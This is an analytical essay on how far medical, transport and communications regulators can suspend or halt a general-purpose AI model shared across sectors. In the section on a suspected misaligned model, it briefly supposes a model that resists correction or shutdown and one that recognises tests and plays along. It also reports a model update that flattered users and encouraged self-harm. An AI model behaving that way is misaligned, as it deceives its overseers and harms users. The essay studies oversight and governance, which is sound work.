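# The limits of sector regulators' authority over general-purpose AI models

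## How one AI model comes under many regulators

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is trained broadly enough that companies can build it into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Few governments have a regulator for such models. Most instead have sector regulators, public bodies whose powers cover one field, such as medicine, transport, finance or communications. Each oversees the use of AI in its field alongside its older work. The UK's stated policy is to rely on existing regulators, but Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) warned in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* that this could be ineffective, especially for general-purpose systems that affect several sectors.

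Dividing oversight by sector works well for faults in products. If medical software gives wrong doses, the medical regulator can deal with it and the banking supervisor need not get involved. The division works less well when the fault is in the underlying model, because a hospital and a bank may both use the same model, and the company that trained it may answer to neither regulator.

### The supply chain and its switches

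Suppose four organisations use different products built on the same AI model. A hospital uses its product to summarise clinicians' notes, a bank to screen payments for fraud, a haulier to assign loads and drivers, and a phone company to run a customer service chatbot. The organisations have no dealings with one another and may not know that they share a model.

Each product depends on a chain of companies. The developer trains the model and usually runs it for others. A cloud company supplies the servers and often sells access to the model too. An integrator builds the product on top of the model, and the deployer is the hospital, bank, haulier or phone company that uses it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a typical case, a phone company's chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and runs on another's servers, while a third adds safety filters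 and company-specific knowledge. One firm can also fill several roles, as OpenAI does by training models, selling access to them and running its own chatbot.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed map of these links. They collected more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract about 9,700 relationships between organisations. Some links run through an intermediary. ByteDance, for example, reached OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud. Among ties between companies, the most connected tenth held about 80% of all recorded relationships and about 85% of those concerning models. Concentration rose over the period even as more companies joined. These figures count reported relationships, not revenue or use, and the search started from 36 large model providers,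 so they lean towards well-known companies. They still make it likely that a small number of models underlie a great many products.

Each company in the chain can stop use of the model in a different way. The deployer can stop using the product, and the hospital's clinicians can go back to reading the notes themselves. A deployer that buys models through a cloud company may also be able to block one of them across its whole organisation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers such controls for the Chinese DeepSeek models, but they do not cover copies that a customer has imported or runs directly on rented servers. The integrator can withdraw its product from every customer or replace the model it runs on.

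The position is less clear at the cloud step. AWS explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it runs each developer's models in dedicated accounts inside its own network, and that the developers cannot access those accounts. AWS presents this as a privacy promise, but the arrangement also suggests that a developer would need AWS to act, or at least cooperate, to stop its model there.

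The developer has the most far-reaching power to switch off a model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies at the top of the chain keep access to the core components and can control the systems they release. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users understand best what they will do with a system, though they may not know about weaknesses that companies further up the chain have already found, and nobody sees the whole chain. The developer can therefore turn off the hospital's summariser without knowing that a hospital uses it.

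### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this assumes that the model is hosted, meaning that the developer or a cloud company keeps its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, and customers send requests over a network. Some developers instead publish the weights. Anyone with a copy of these "open weights" and suitable hardware can run the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show how hosted and open-weight releases differ. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Withdrawing an open-weight model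 makes it harder to find, but no one can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

Sites that distribute open weights can delist a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a real obstacle for casual misusers, though a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after release, including monitoring use, limiting its rate, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. It notes that the developer loses each of these powers over any downloaded copy. Developers can try to plant watermarks or fingerprints in the weights to keep copies traceable, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these signals are harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones.

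The two categories overlap in practice. AWS hosts DeepSeek's open-weight models and could stop serving them without affecting downloaded copies. A deployer can also host a model on its own machines, an arrangement that *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) includes in its list of roles. If the hospital did this, only the hospital could switch off its copy. The model in the four-sector example is a hosted one, which makes it easier to stop.

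### The ladder of stopping

"Stopping a model" can mean several things. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave developers an early and still useful list of options, which range from blocking particular users, through limiting how often or for what purpose people may use a model, to shutting it down completely. They wrote the list for hosted models and said that most of the options could not be enforced for open ones. For regulation, the options can be ranked from least to most restrictive.

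| Step | Effect in the four-sector example | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one use | The hospital's summariser stops and the other three products carry on | Deployer, integrator, or the developer through its terms of use |
| Block some users | Named customers lose access, whatever they use the model for | Developer or cloud company |
| Return to an older version | All four products run on the model's predecessor | Developer |
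| Stop serving the model | All four products lose the model | Developer, together with any cloud company that runs it |
| Try to recall copies | Nothing to recall, unless the weights have leaked | Nobody, reliably |

A sector suspension is an order or decision that applies the first step across one field. For example, it could bar all hospitals from using the model while banks continue to use it. A model halt is the fourth step, and it happened to two Claude models in June 2026 after an export-control order.

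The lower steps are gentler but require more information. A developer can cut off medical uses alone only if it knows which customers serve hospitals, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the people using a product built on the model are harder to identify than the customers who pay for direct access. The developer may see only a software company's account. Going back to an older version may not help, because that version may have the same fault. For that reason, O'Brien and colleagues also list pulling earlier versions as an option.

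Shutting down a model, the most severe response, breaks the products built on it, which in some industries could cause deaths or serious economic damage. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree in advance, by contract, that they may restrict access, and to arrange for another model, an older version or people to take over the work. They also suggest keeping a list of vetted, safety-critical customers who keep access when others lose it. Early shutdowns offer little reassurance because they happened before anyone had come to depend on the models: Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days.

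### A suspicion about the model itself

Suppose the regulators in the four sectors come to suspect that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Misalignment is different from failure at a task, such as when the summariser leaves out allergies or the fraud screen blocks honest customers. Someone can measure those failures in the product and perhaps fix them there.

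An unintended goal would come from training, which took place before any of the four products existed. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write that dangerous capabilities, including behaviour that resists correction or shutdown, are established in training, inherited by every system built on the model, and not revealed by any single application. Integrators adjust models for their own purposes, usually by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. As Wang and colleagues explain, fine-tuning modifies a working model rather than building a new one, and the integrator can do it without knowing how the developer made the original. The hospital's supplier is therefore poorly placed to find an unintended goal, let alone remove it.

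A model's good behaviour in one product is also weak evidence of how it will behave in others. It has fewer chances to misbehave when it only summarises text than when it can issue instructions in a dispatch system. A deceptive model might recognise a test and "play along", a possibility that O'Brien and colleagues raised in 2023.

Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should generally target the uses and consequences of AI rather than the model itself. A general-purpose model has no specific purpose, and the risks of a lending tool built on it have little in common with those of a program that writes children's stories. Rules for the model itself tend to rely on whatever is easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training. Wang and colleagues add that the same model can behave very differently after different fine-tuning and prompting, so the integrator may have caused a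 product's strange behavior.

This argument is persuasive for harms that arise from use, but much less so for a defect that is present wherever the model is used. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases by accepting rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, under three conditions: rules about use are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the benefits outweigh the harms. A suspected hidden goal is clearly attributable to the technology. Whether it is plausible depends on the regulators' evidence, and each regulator sees only its own sector.

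### Three legal hooks

A regulator also needs a legal hook, the fact that gives it power over something. In the four sectors there are three main kinds.

Some regulators have authority over products. Medical regulators oversee devices and software, and their authority over an item often depends on its intended use, the purpose its maker gives it. The same summarising software might count as a medical product or as office equipment, depending on what the maker claims for it. Vehicle safety law also applies to products.

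Sector regulators can also reach an AI model through the firms they license, such as banks and, in some cases, hauliers. A bank's supervisor can ask about any tool the bank relies on, whoever made it. Schwab and colleagues cite the United Arab Emirates, where the central bank has issued guidance that banks should have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Although the guidance is not a statute, a bank that ignores it puts its licence at risk.

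Communications law mostly uses the third hook, the type of service, so anyone who runs a phone network or an online platform takes on duties. For instance, a 2024 Australian online-safety standard places duties on the supplier of an internet service, not on the supplier of a model.

The model in the example falls outside all three. It has no specific intended use until somebody builds something with it, it is not a licensed firm, and supplying it to a phone company does not make its developer a phone company. A developer can still become subject to regulation by doing something else, such as selling a medical product or running a public chatbot, but the regulator's authority then comes from that product or service.

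### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues provide the best available measure of how far AI governance relies on such hooks. They examined twenty jurisdictions with no frontier AI developer, including the UK, the European Union, Japan, India and Brazil. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills. A document counted only if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class of it, such as generative AI, or contained provisions responding to risks specific to such AI. They recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they noted who bore the duty and what legal force it had. A language model proposed most entries, and a researcher checked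 each against the original text.

Schwab and colleagues' final set had 101 documents containing 382 provisions. They classified a document as sectoral if it governed a field of activity and dealt with AI within it, and as horizontal if it was about AI as such. Twenty-five documents were sectoral, and these contained 97 of the provisions, about a quarter of each total. Financial services had the most provisions of any sector (21), while health had eight. The nine sectors they list do not include transport.

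The central finding about sectoral rules is that they reach only people with whom the regulator already has a relationship. That relationship helps with enforcement. None of the five financial documents is a statute, yet a body with enforcement powers backs 15 of their 21 provisions, because a supervisor writing to its own licensees can expect an answer. But the relationship also limits what the rules cover. Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions call for an evaluation of the model itself, three from Singapore and one from the UK, and none of the four is enforceable. Every enforceable sectoral provision concerns a system already running inside a supervised organisation. Sectoral rules also tend to keep their old triggers, so a model failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may trigger no duty.

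The count omits the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. It also omits older sector law that doesn't mention general-purpose AI, which gives medical and transport regulators many of their strongest powers. It covers only what the documents require, not how regulators use them. In the UK, Schwab and colleagues found 44 provisions, of which 12 are binding. All 12 are in two sectoral statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

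## What medical and transport regulators can stop

Product laws let medical and transport regulators keep a product off the market, make the manufacturer repair it or, if it is an aircraft, ground it. But a regulator must first show that its target is the kind of product the law covers, and a general-purpose model usually isn't.

### How software becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its authority over a piece of software depends first on whether the software is a device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article, including any component, part or accessory, intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease.

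*Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing paper for its outside advisers, defines intended use as the general purpose of a product or function. Intended use depends on the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The maker's claims are the most obvious evidence of that intent, but the FDA can also consider the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

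Some software with a medical purpose is still not a device, because Congress excluded it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exclusions include software for running a health facility, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, and some clinical decision support software, meaning tools that help clinicians reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's current guidance, sets out four criteria for decision support. The software must meet all of them to escape device law:

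1. Its maker does not intend it to process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives support or recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

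Even when a product is a device, the FDA may decide not to enforce the rules because the risk is low, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. It extended this policy in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. The FDA still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program can now suggest a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours remains under full oversight, because a clinician would have little time to check the basis for the prediction.

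The law firm Covington saw no fundamental deregulation in these changes (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). It also noted that the FDA had announced no new policy on consumer health chatbots and had not directly addressed how AI products could meet the criteria.

The hospital's summariser is probably not a device under these rules. The FDA treats help with clinical documentation as an administrative function, and its guidance lists patient summaries as an example of non-device software. If the supplier added a feature that warned that a patient might develop sepsis in the next few hours, that feature would be a device, even if the model and the hospital stayed the same. An error can also make it unclear whether software is a device. The FDA's 2024 paper describes a product meant to summarise a consultation that instead invents a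 diagnosis nobody had raised.

### The model and the general chatbot

The FDA accepts that developers generally do not intend foundation models to be used as medical devices. But a company that builds on such a model to make a product with a medical purpose may still be making a device.

The FDA's quality rules place their duties on the manufacturer of the finished device and exempt companies that only make parts, even though the legal definition of a device includes components. A model inside a medical product looks like such a component. The agency treats off-the-shelf software similarly. A manufacturer that uses it gives up control over how the software changes but stays responsible for the device's safety. If the software is a foundation model, the manufacturer may not be able to find out how the developer trained it, or on what data.

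In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, with no separate evaluation of the foundation model. The agency asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to the model developer's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, monitoring after release might need to cover the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model.

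The paper's most novel idea is a voluntary "master file" of information about a model, which its developer would give to the FDA. With the developer's permission, device manufacturers could refer to the file when applying for authorisation. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the developer could take part without becoming the sponsor of any device. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing would not authorise the model for medical use. Filing also would not give the FDA any power to stop the model.

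The ideas in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are not yet policy, and the agency says on the paper's web page that it does not address whether they would need new legal authority. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for monitoring devices after release might. FDA's paper drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include foundation model providers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber asks the agency not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition.

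General chatbots are more contentious because people use them for medical advice. Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues that the FDA should already be regulating ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. OpenAI says that the product, which can draw on users' health records, is not for diagnosis or treatment. The essay argues that a disclaimer cannot settle intended use, since the FDA may also consider how customers use a product. It adds that if OpenAI has not built in safeguards against use for diagnosis, that use is part of the design. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) makes a similar case about chatbots that behave like therapists.

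This argument is fairly strong for a product with "Health" in its name and access to medical records. It is weaker for a chatbot that also writes code and plans holidays, since medical questions are only one of its thousands of uses. If the FDA accepted the argument in full, the agency would gain authority over ChatGPT Health, but the underlying model would still be available to everyone else who builds on it.

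### A test of two language models

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether a developer's instructions could keep GPT-4 and Llama 3 from producing device-like output. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a physician's office, that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must therefore avoid specific diagnoses or directives, especially in emergencies. Their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, describes the design in detail.

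The researchers then gave each model scenarios in cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each scenario, the first request was about preventive care, the second was about an emergency, such as cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and the third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran every scenario five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

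| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama 3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3 started to give device-like advice in a few preventive-care answers, then replaced it with a refusal. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their table of selected recommendations shows Llama 3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose, which is not standard care.

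The percentages describe models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, and Meta followed Llama 3 with Llama 4 in 2025. The test also used the FDA's 2022 guidance, which was revised in 2026. The revision would probably not change the emergency results, because the agency still treats time-critical advice as a device function. More fundamentally, device-like output does not by itself make a model a device, because the legal test is what the maker intended. The study showed that an instruction in a prompt did not keep these models within an intended use, which the FDA's system assumes a product has.

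### What the FDA can order

The FDA has strong powers over any product that counts as a device. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, by removing or correcting the device and reporting to the agency. If a manufacturer refuses, the FDA can use its compulsory powers under the Act, but only if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It then orders the companies responsible to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The companies can have a hearing within ten days, after which the FDA can extend the order to a recall. It cannot recall devices from hospitals if removing them would be more dangerous than leaving them in place, a limit that could matter once clinicians depend on an AI tool.

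The FDA can suspend or withdraw its approval of a high-risk device, and it can ban an entire type of device. If a company sells a device without the authorisation it needs, the agency can send a warning letter and ask a court for a seizure order or an injunction.

An FDA order could target a specific model, for instance by telling a manufacturer to stop distributing any version of its sepsis tool that runs on that model. But to suspend the model across medicine, the agency would have to find the devices that use it and make its case against each one. Its public records don't reliably show which devices those are. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, a list of authorised medical software with links to foundation models, includes several products whose FDA summaries use only generic wording. One is Saige-Dx from DeepHealth, a company that had publicly announced a partnership to build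 on another company's foundation model. The FDA could ask manufacturers directly, but it has no register to consult.

### The British position

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts with the maker's purpose. It said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed, adapted or directed towards medical purposes probably is one. NHS England said in its 2025 guidance on AI "scribes", which write up consultations, that a product using generative AI to summarise is likely to qualify as a device. The hospital's summariser could therefore come under device law in London but not in Boston.

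If it did, the MHRA could use a suspension notice under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 to stop its supply. British device rules may also create problems for a product well before that. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the UK and the EU both require manufacturers to assess and validate changes in a structured way. That is hard for a manufacturer when the developer can change the hosted model at its discretion. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* finds a related problem in EU law, where a manufacturer must define and estimate a device's risks even though the model inside it keeps general abilities unrelated to the medical task.

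### Vehicle recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety on American roads. Its main statute, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, covers motor vehicles and "motor vehicle equipment", which includes any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally built, along with replacement parts and accessories. Unlike the FDA, NHTSA does not approve products before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency usually acts after a problem appears on the road.

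A recall requires a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle part can be defective if it fails in a significant number of cases during normal use, meaning more than a trivial number. This test is harder to apply to software because every copy can contain the same error without it having caused a crash. In an enforcement bulletin on automated technology, NHTSA (2016) took the view that a software defect exists once someone knows the root cause of the hazard, even if nothing has failed yet. According to ArentFox Schiff's *NHTSA Asserts Broad Authority Over New Vehicle Technologies*, an earlier draft of the bulletin also claimed authority over automation, crash-avoidance systems and software updates sold after purchase.

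A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it. It must then notify owners and repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price. If it refuses, NHTSA can investigate, hear the company's case and order a recall. Dealers may not sell new vehicles covered by a recall until they are repaired, but NHTSA generally cannot forbid owners to drive recalled vehicles they already have. Software defects can often be repaired by download. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autopilot driver-assistance system and carried out the recall through a remote update.

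The law treats a defect in original equipment as a defect in the vehicle, so the vehicle manufacturer must carry out the recall even if another company made the part. A supplier that sold the same defective part to several vehicle manufacturers must also report the defect. The largest example is Takata, whose airbag inflators could explode and throw metal fragments at occupants. About 67 million of the inflators, in vehicles from 19 manufacturers, were subject to recall in the United States.

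A developer whose model ran inside trucks from several manufacturers could be in Takata's position. A hosted model, which runs in a data centre and is reached over a mobile network, is less clearly a "component of a motor vehicle". NHTSA could avoid the question by acting against the vehicle manufacturer, because the vehicle is defective whether the bad instruction came from the truck or the data centre.

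General-purpose models are already in cars, mostly as voice assistants. Volkswagen added ChatGPT to its voice assistant in 2024 and said ChatGPT had no access to vehicle data. Tesla introduced Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, in 2025, but at first Grok could not issue commands to the car. A fault in either assistant would be hard to call a safety defect unless it distracted drivers or gave them dangerous advice. These models are also moving towards driving the car. In 2024 Waymo, Google's sister company, described a research system called EMMA that was built on Gemini and planned a car's path directly from camera images. A defect in that kind of system would clearly fall within NHTSA's powers.

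The haulier in the four-sector example uses software to assign loads and drivers from an office. The software is neither a vehicle nor vehicle equipment, so NHTSA cannot recall it. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, however, regulates haulage companies. If the software assigned exhausted drivers, the agency could declare an imminent hazard and order the haulier to stop all or part of its operations. The statute allows only the restrictions needed to remove the hazard, so the order might only require people to assign drivers instead of the software. In Great Britain, traffic commissioners can suspend or revoke a haulier's operating licence.

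### Grounding aircraft

Aviation regulators have more control, because they approve aircraft designs before the aircraft enter service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft, its production, every individual aircraft and the airlines. Flight software goes through the same process. Under the usual industry standard, developers trace the software to written requirements and test it against them. A language model would be hard to certify this way, because nobody writes requirements for its individual weights. General-purpose models are therefore more likely to enter aviation through offices and maintenance departments than through flight controls.

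The FAA usually handles a problem found later with an airworthiness directive, which it issues when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other products of the same design. No one may then operate an affected aircraft except as the directive allows. In January 2024 the agency used an emergency directive to ground 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft after a panel blew out of one in flight. It can also issue an emergency order, as it did in March 2019 when it stopped all flights of the 737 MAX 8 and 9 by US airlines or in US airspace.

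Grounding differs from a vehicle recall in two ways that matter for AI. It binds the operator as well as the manufacturer, so use stops at once. A directive can also apply to an "appliance", meaning equipment used in operating or controlling aircraft in flight, regardless of which aircraft carries it. The FAA could therefore use one rule to ground every aircraft type that carried a particular faulty flight computer. If a general-purpose model were ever part of such a computer, this would be the closest thing in product law to stopping a shared model everywhere. The rule would still apply only to aviation, so an airline could keep using the same model to answer customers' emails.

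### The orders in the four-sector example

This section assumes that the medical and transport regulators both decide to act on their suspicions about the model. Product law mostly doesn't cover the original products, so the table adds three variations on them.

| Product | Who could order what | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital summariser | The FDA probably could not act. The MHRA might order the integrator to stop supplying it. | In the US, everything, including the summariser |
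| Summariser with a sepsis warning | The FDA could order the integrator to stop distributing the warning feature and tell hospitals to stop using it. | The ordinary summaries, if the integrator can separate them, and all non-medical products |
| Haulier's dispatch tool | The motor carrier agency could order the haulier to stop the dangerous part of its operations. | The same tool at every other haulier |
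| Driving system built into trucks | NHTSA could order the truck manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy. | The dispatch tool, and trucks whose owners ignore the notice |
| Flight computer | The FAA could forbid airlines to fly aircraft that carry it. | The model in airline offices and airports |

The bank's fraud screen and the phone company's chatbot would keep running under every order in the table. So would the model, because none of these orders requires the developer to stop serving it. Even if the two regulators agreed about the cause, they could not halt the model by combining their orders.

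### Whether product powers are enough

There is a reasonable case that regulators' powers over products are enough. People come to harm through products, so a regulator that stops the dangerous ones prevents harm in its field without cutting off a useful model elsewhere. Manufacturers cannot escape responsibility by blaming a supplier, which gives them good reason to demand information, testing and notice of changes from the developer. If a model could not be used in medical devices or vehicles, its developer would want to fix it. The Takata recalls show that product law can deal with a fault shared across an industry. Wang and colleagues take a similar view and want regulators to concentrate on uses.

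The argument holds for a known fault in a regulated product. If the model confused milligrams with micrograms, the FDA could remove the affected devices, and the manufacturers could switch models or add a check, while the fraud screen kept running.

This argument is much less convincing for the suspected misalignment in the example. The hospital's summariser and the haulier's dispatch tool are ordinary uses of a language model and fall largely outside the product laws. Clinicians who lost an approved tool could also turn to a general chatbot that those laws don't cover. The repair is harder too. Takata's customers could fit a different inflator and inspect the result, whereas an integrator can only replace the model, perhaps with another from the same developer. Even the Takata recalls were slow. Honda began recalling cars with the inflators in 2008, but Takata did not accept that they were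 defective nationwide until 2015.

Getting enough evidence may be the hardest part of stopping a product. The FDA must find a reasonable probability that a particular device would cause serious harm, and NHTSA's broad view of software defects applies once someone knows the root cause. A suspicion that a model has hidden goals meets neither standard if the products that use it still appear to work. Even the FAA, which can ground a whole aircraft design, did not ground the 737 MAX until three days after a second crash, when satellite data suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways.

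## What communications and online-safety regulators can stop

Duties under communications law mostly don't depend on what a product is for. A phone company has the same duties whether its customers are calling a doctor or ordering a pizza. Supplying a general-purpose model isn't one of the types of service these laws cover, although rules that apply regardless of use might seem to suit such a model.

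### What the FCC governs

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates interstate and international communication by wire and radio in the United States. Under the Communications Act of 1934, it oversees phone companies and other carriers, users of the radio spectrum, and equipment that emits radio signals. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 added restrictions on automated calls. In these areas, the FCC can revoke a radio licence, refuse to authorise a device, or make other carriers reject all calls from a phone company that lets illegal robocalls through.

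A model developer doesn't carry messages between people, and its servers don't need a spectrum licence. A hosted model better fits the statutory definition of an "information service", which includes generating and transforming information over a telecommunications link. The FCC has little direct power over information services. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that even broadband access is an information service, which makes it harder still to argue that the FCC can regulate a model at the other end of the connection.

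The FCC's early inquiries into AI stayed close to its usual work. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two from 2023, one about using AI to manage spectrum and the other about illegal calls and texts. President Trump went further in a December 2025 executive order, which told the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. But an executive order cannot expand the powers Congress gave the agency, and a disclosure standard would not let it stop a model.

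The FCC also keeps a list of communications equipment and services that threaten national security. The list has included products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, since 2022, so the FCC could conceivably add an AI model. But it can add an item only after Congress or a national-security body has judged that item a threat. Listing restricts federal subsidies and approvals of new equipment but does not shut down a service.

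### The ruling on AI voices

In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. The FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company that originated the calls, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024). On 8 February the FCC ruled unanimously that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991's restrictions on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices.

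According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), a telemarketer needs a person's written consent before calling them with an AI voice, even if a human agent is controlling it, unless an exemption applies. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that robocalls with AI voices remain lawful if the caller follows the TCPA's restrictions, although the FCC (2024) announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal.

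The ruling put duties on callers but none on the companies that make voice models. ElevenLabs, whose software reportedly produced the imitation, suspended the user's account without an FCC order. The penalties that followed did not depend on the AI ruling. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that originated the calls, paid $1 million in August 2024 for failing to verify caller identities properly. The next month, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID.

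The FCC also proposed in 2024 requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. Its interpretation of the 1991 Act has since lost some of its force, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the agency's reading of that Act. A court could still easily conclude that a cloned voice is "artificial".

If the phone company's chatbot in the four-sector example only exchanges text on a website, the ruling on voices does not apply. If the chatbot starts calling customers with a synthetic voice, the company must follow the calling rules. If it reveals customers' call records, the company may breach its privacy duties as a carrier. In both cases the FCC would act against the phone company, which could comply by changing the chatbot or replacing its model.

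### Grok on X and Grok on its own

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, has a wider remit because it also enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Its powers over chatbots came under scrutiny in early 2026 because of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. People can use Grok through its own website and app or through an account on X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes how users got Grok to produce realistic images that "undressed" real women and children.

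Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation into its handling of the images on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The investigation would examine whether X had assessed the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, including when it made significant changes to its service. It would also examine whether X had taken appropriate steps to prevent people from seeing such content, whether it had removed illegal images quickly, and how it protected children from pornography.

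These duties applied because X is a "user-to-user service", where people can encounter content that others have posted. Part 3 of the Act regulates these services and search services. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that an AI image shared on a social network counts as user-generated content, just like one made by a person.

The standalone Grok service was a different matter. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said that the Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if the chatbot:

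- only lets people interact with the chatbot, and not with other users;
- does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers; and
- cannot generate pornographic content.

A chatbot that fails one of these tests comes under the Act, but perhaps only in part. For example, the provider of a chatbot that searches the web has duties about its search results, but those duties do not generally cover images the chatbot creates without searching. The same picture from the same model can therefore have different legal consequences, depending on whether the chatbot searched for it.

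| Use of the model | Position under the Act in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| A user posts a Grok image on X | X must deal with it under Part 3 if it is illegal |
| A chatbot shows an image it found by searching the web | Part 3 covers it as search content |
| A chatbot creates an image in a private conversation, and users cannot share it there | Part 3 does not apply |
| The image in that conversation is pornographic | Part 5 requires age checks to keep children out |
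| A bank's fraud screen runs on the same model | The Act does not apply |

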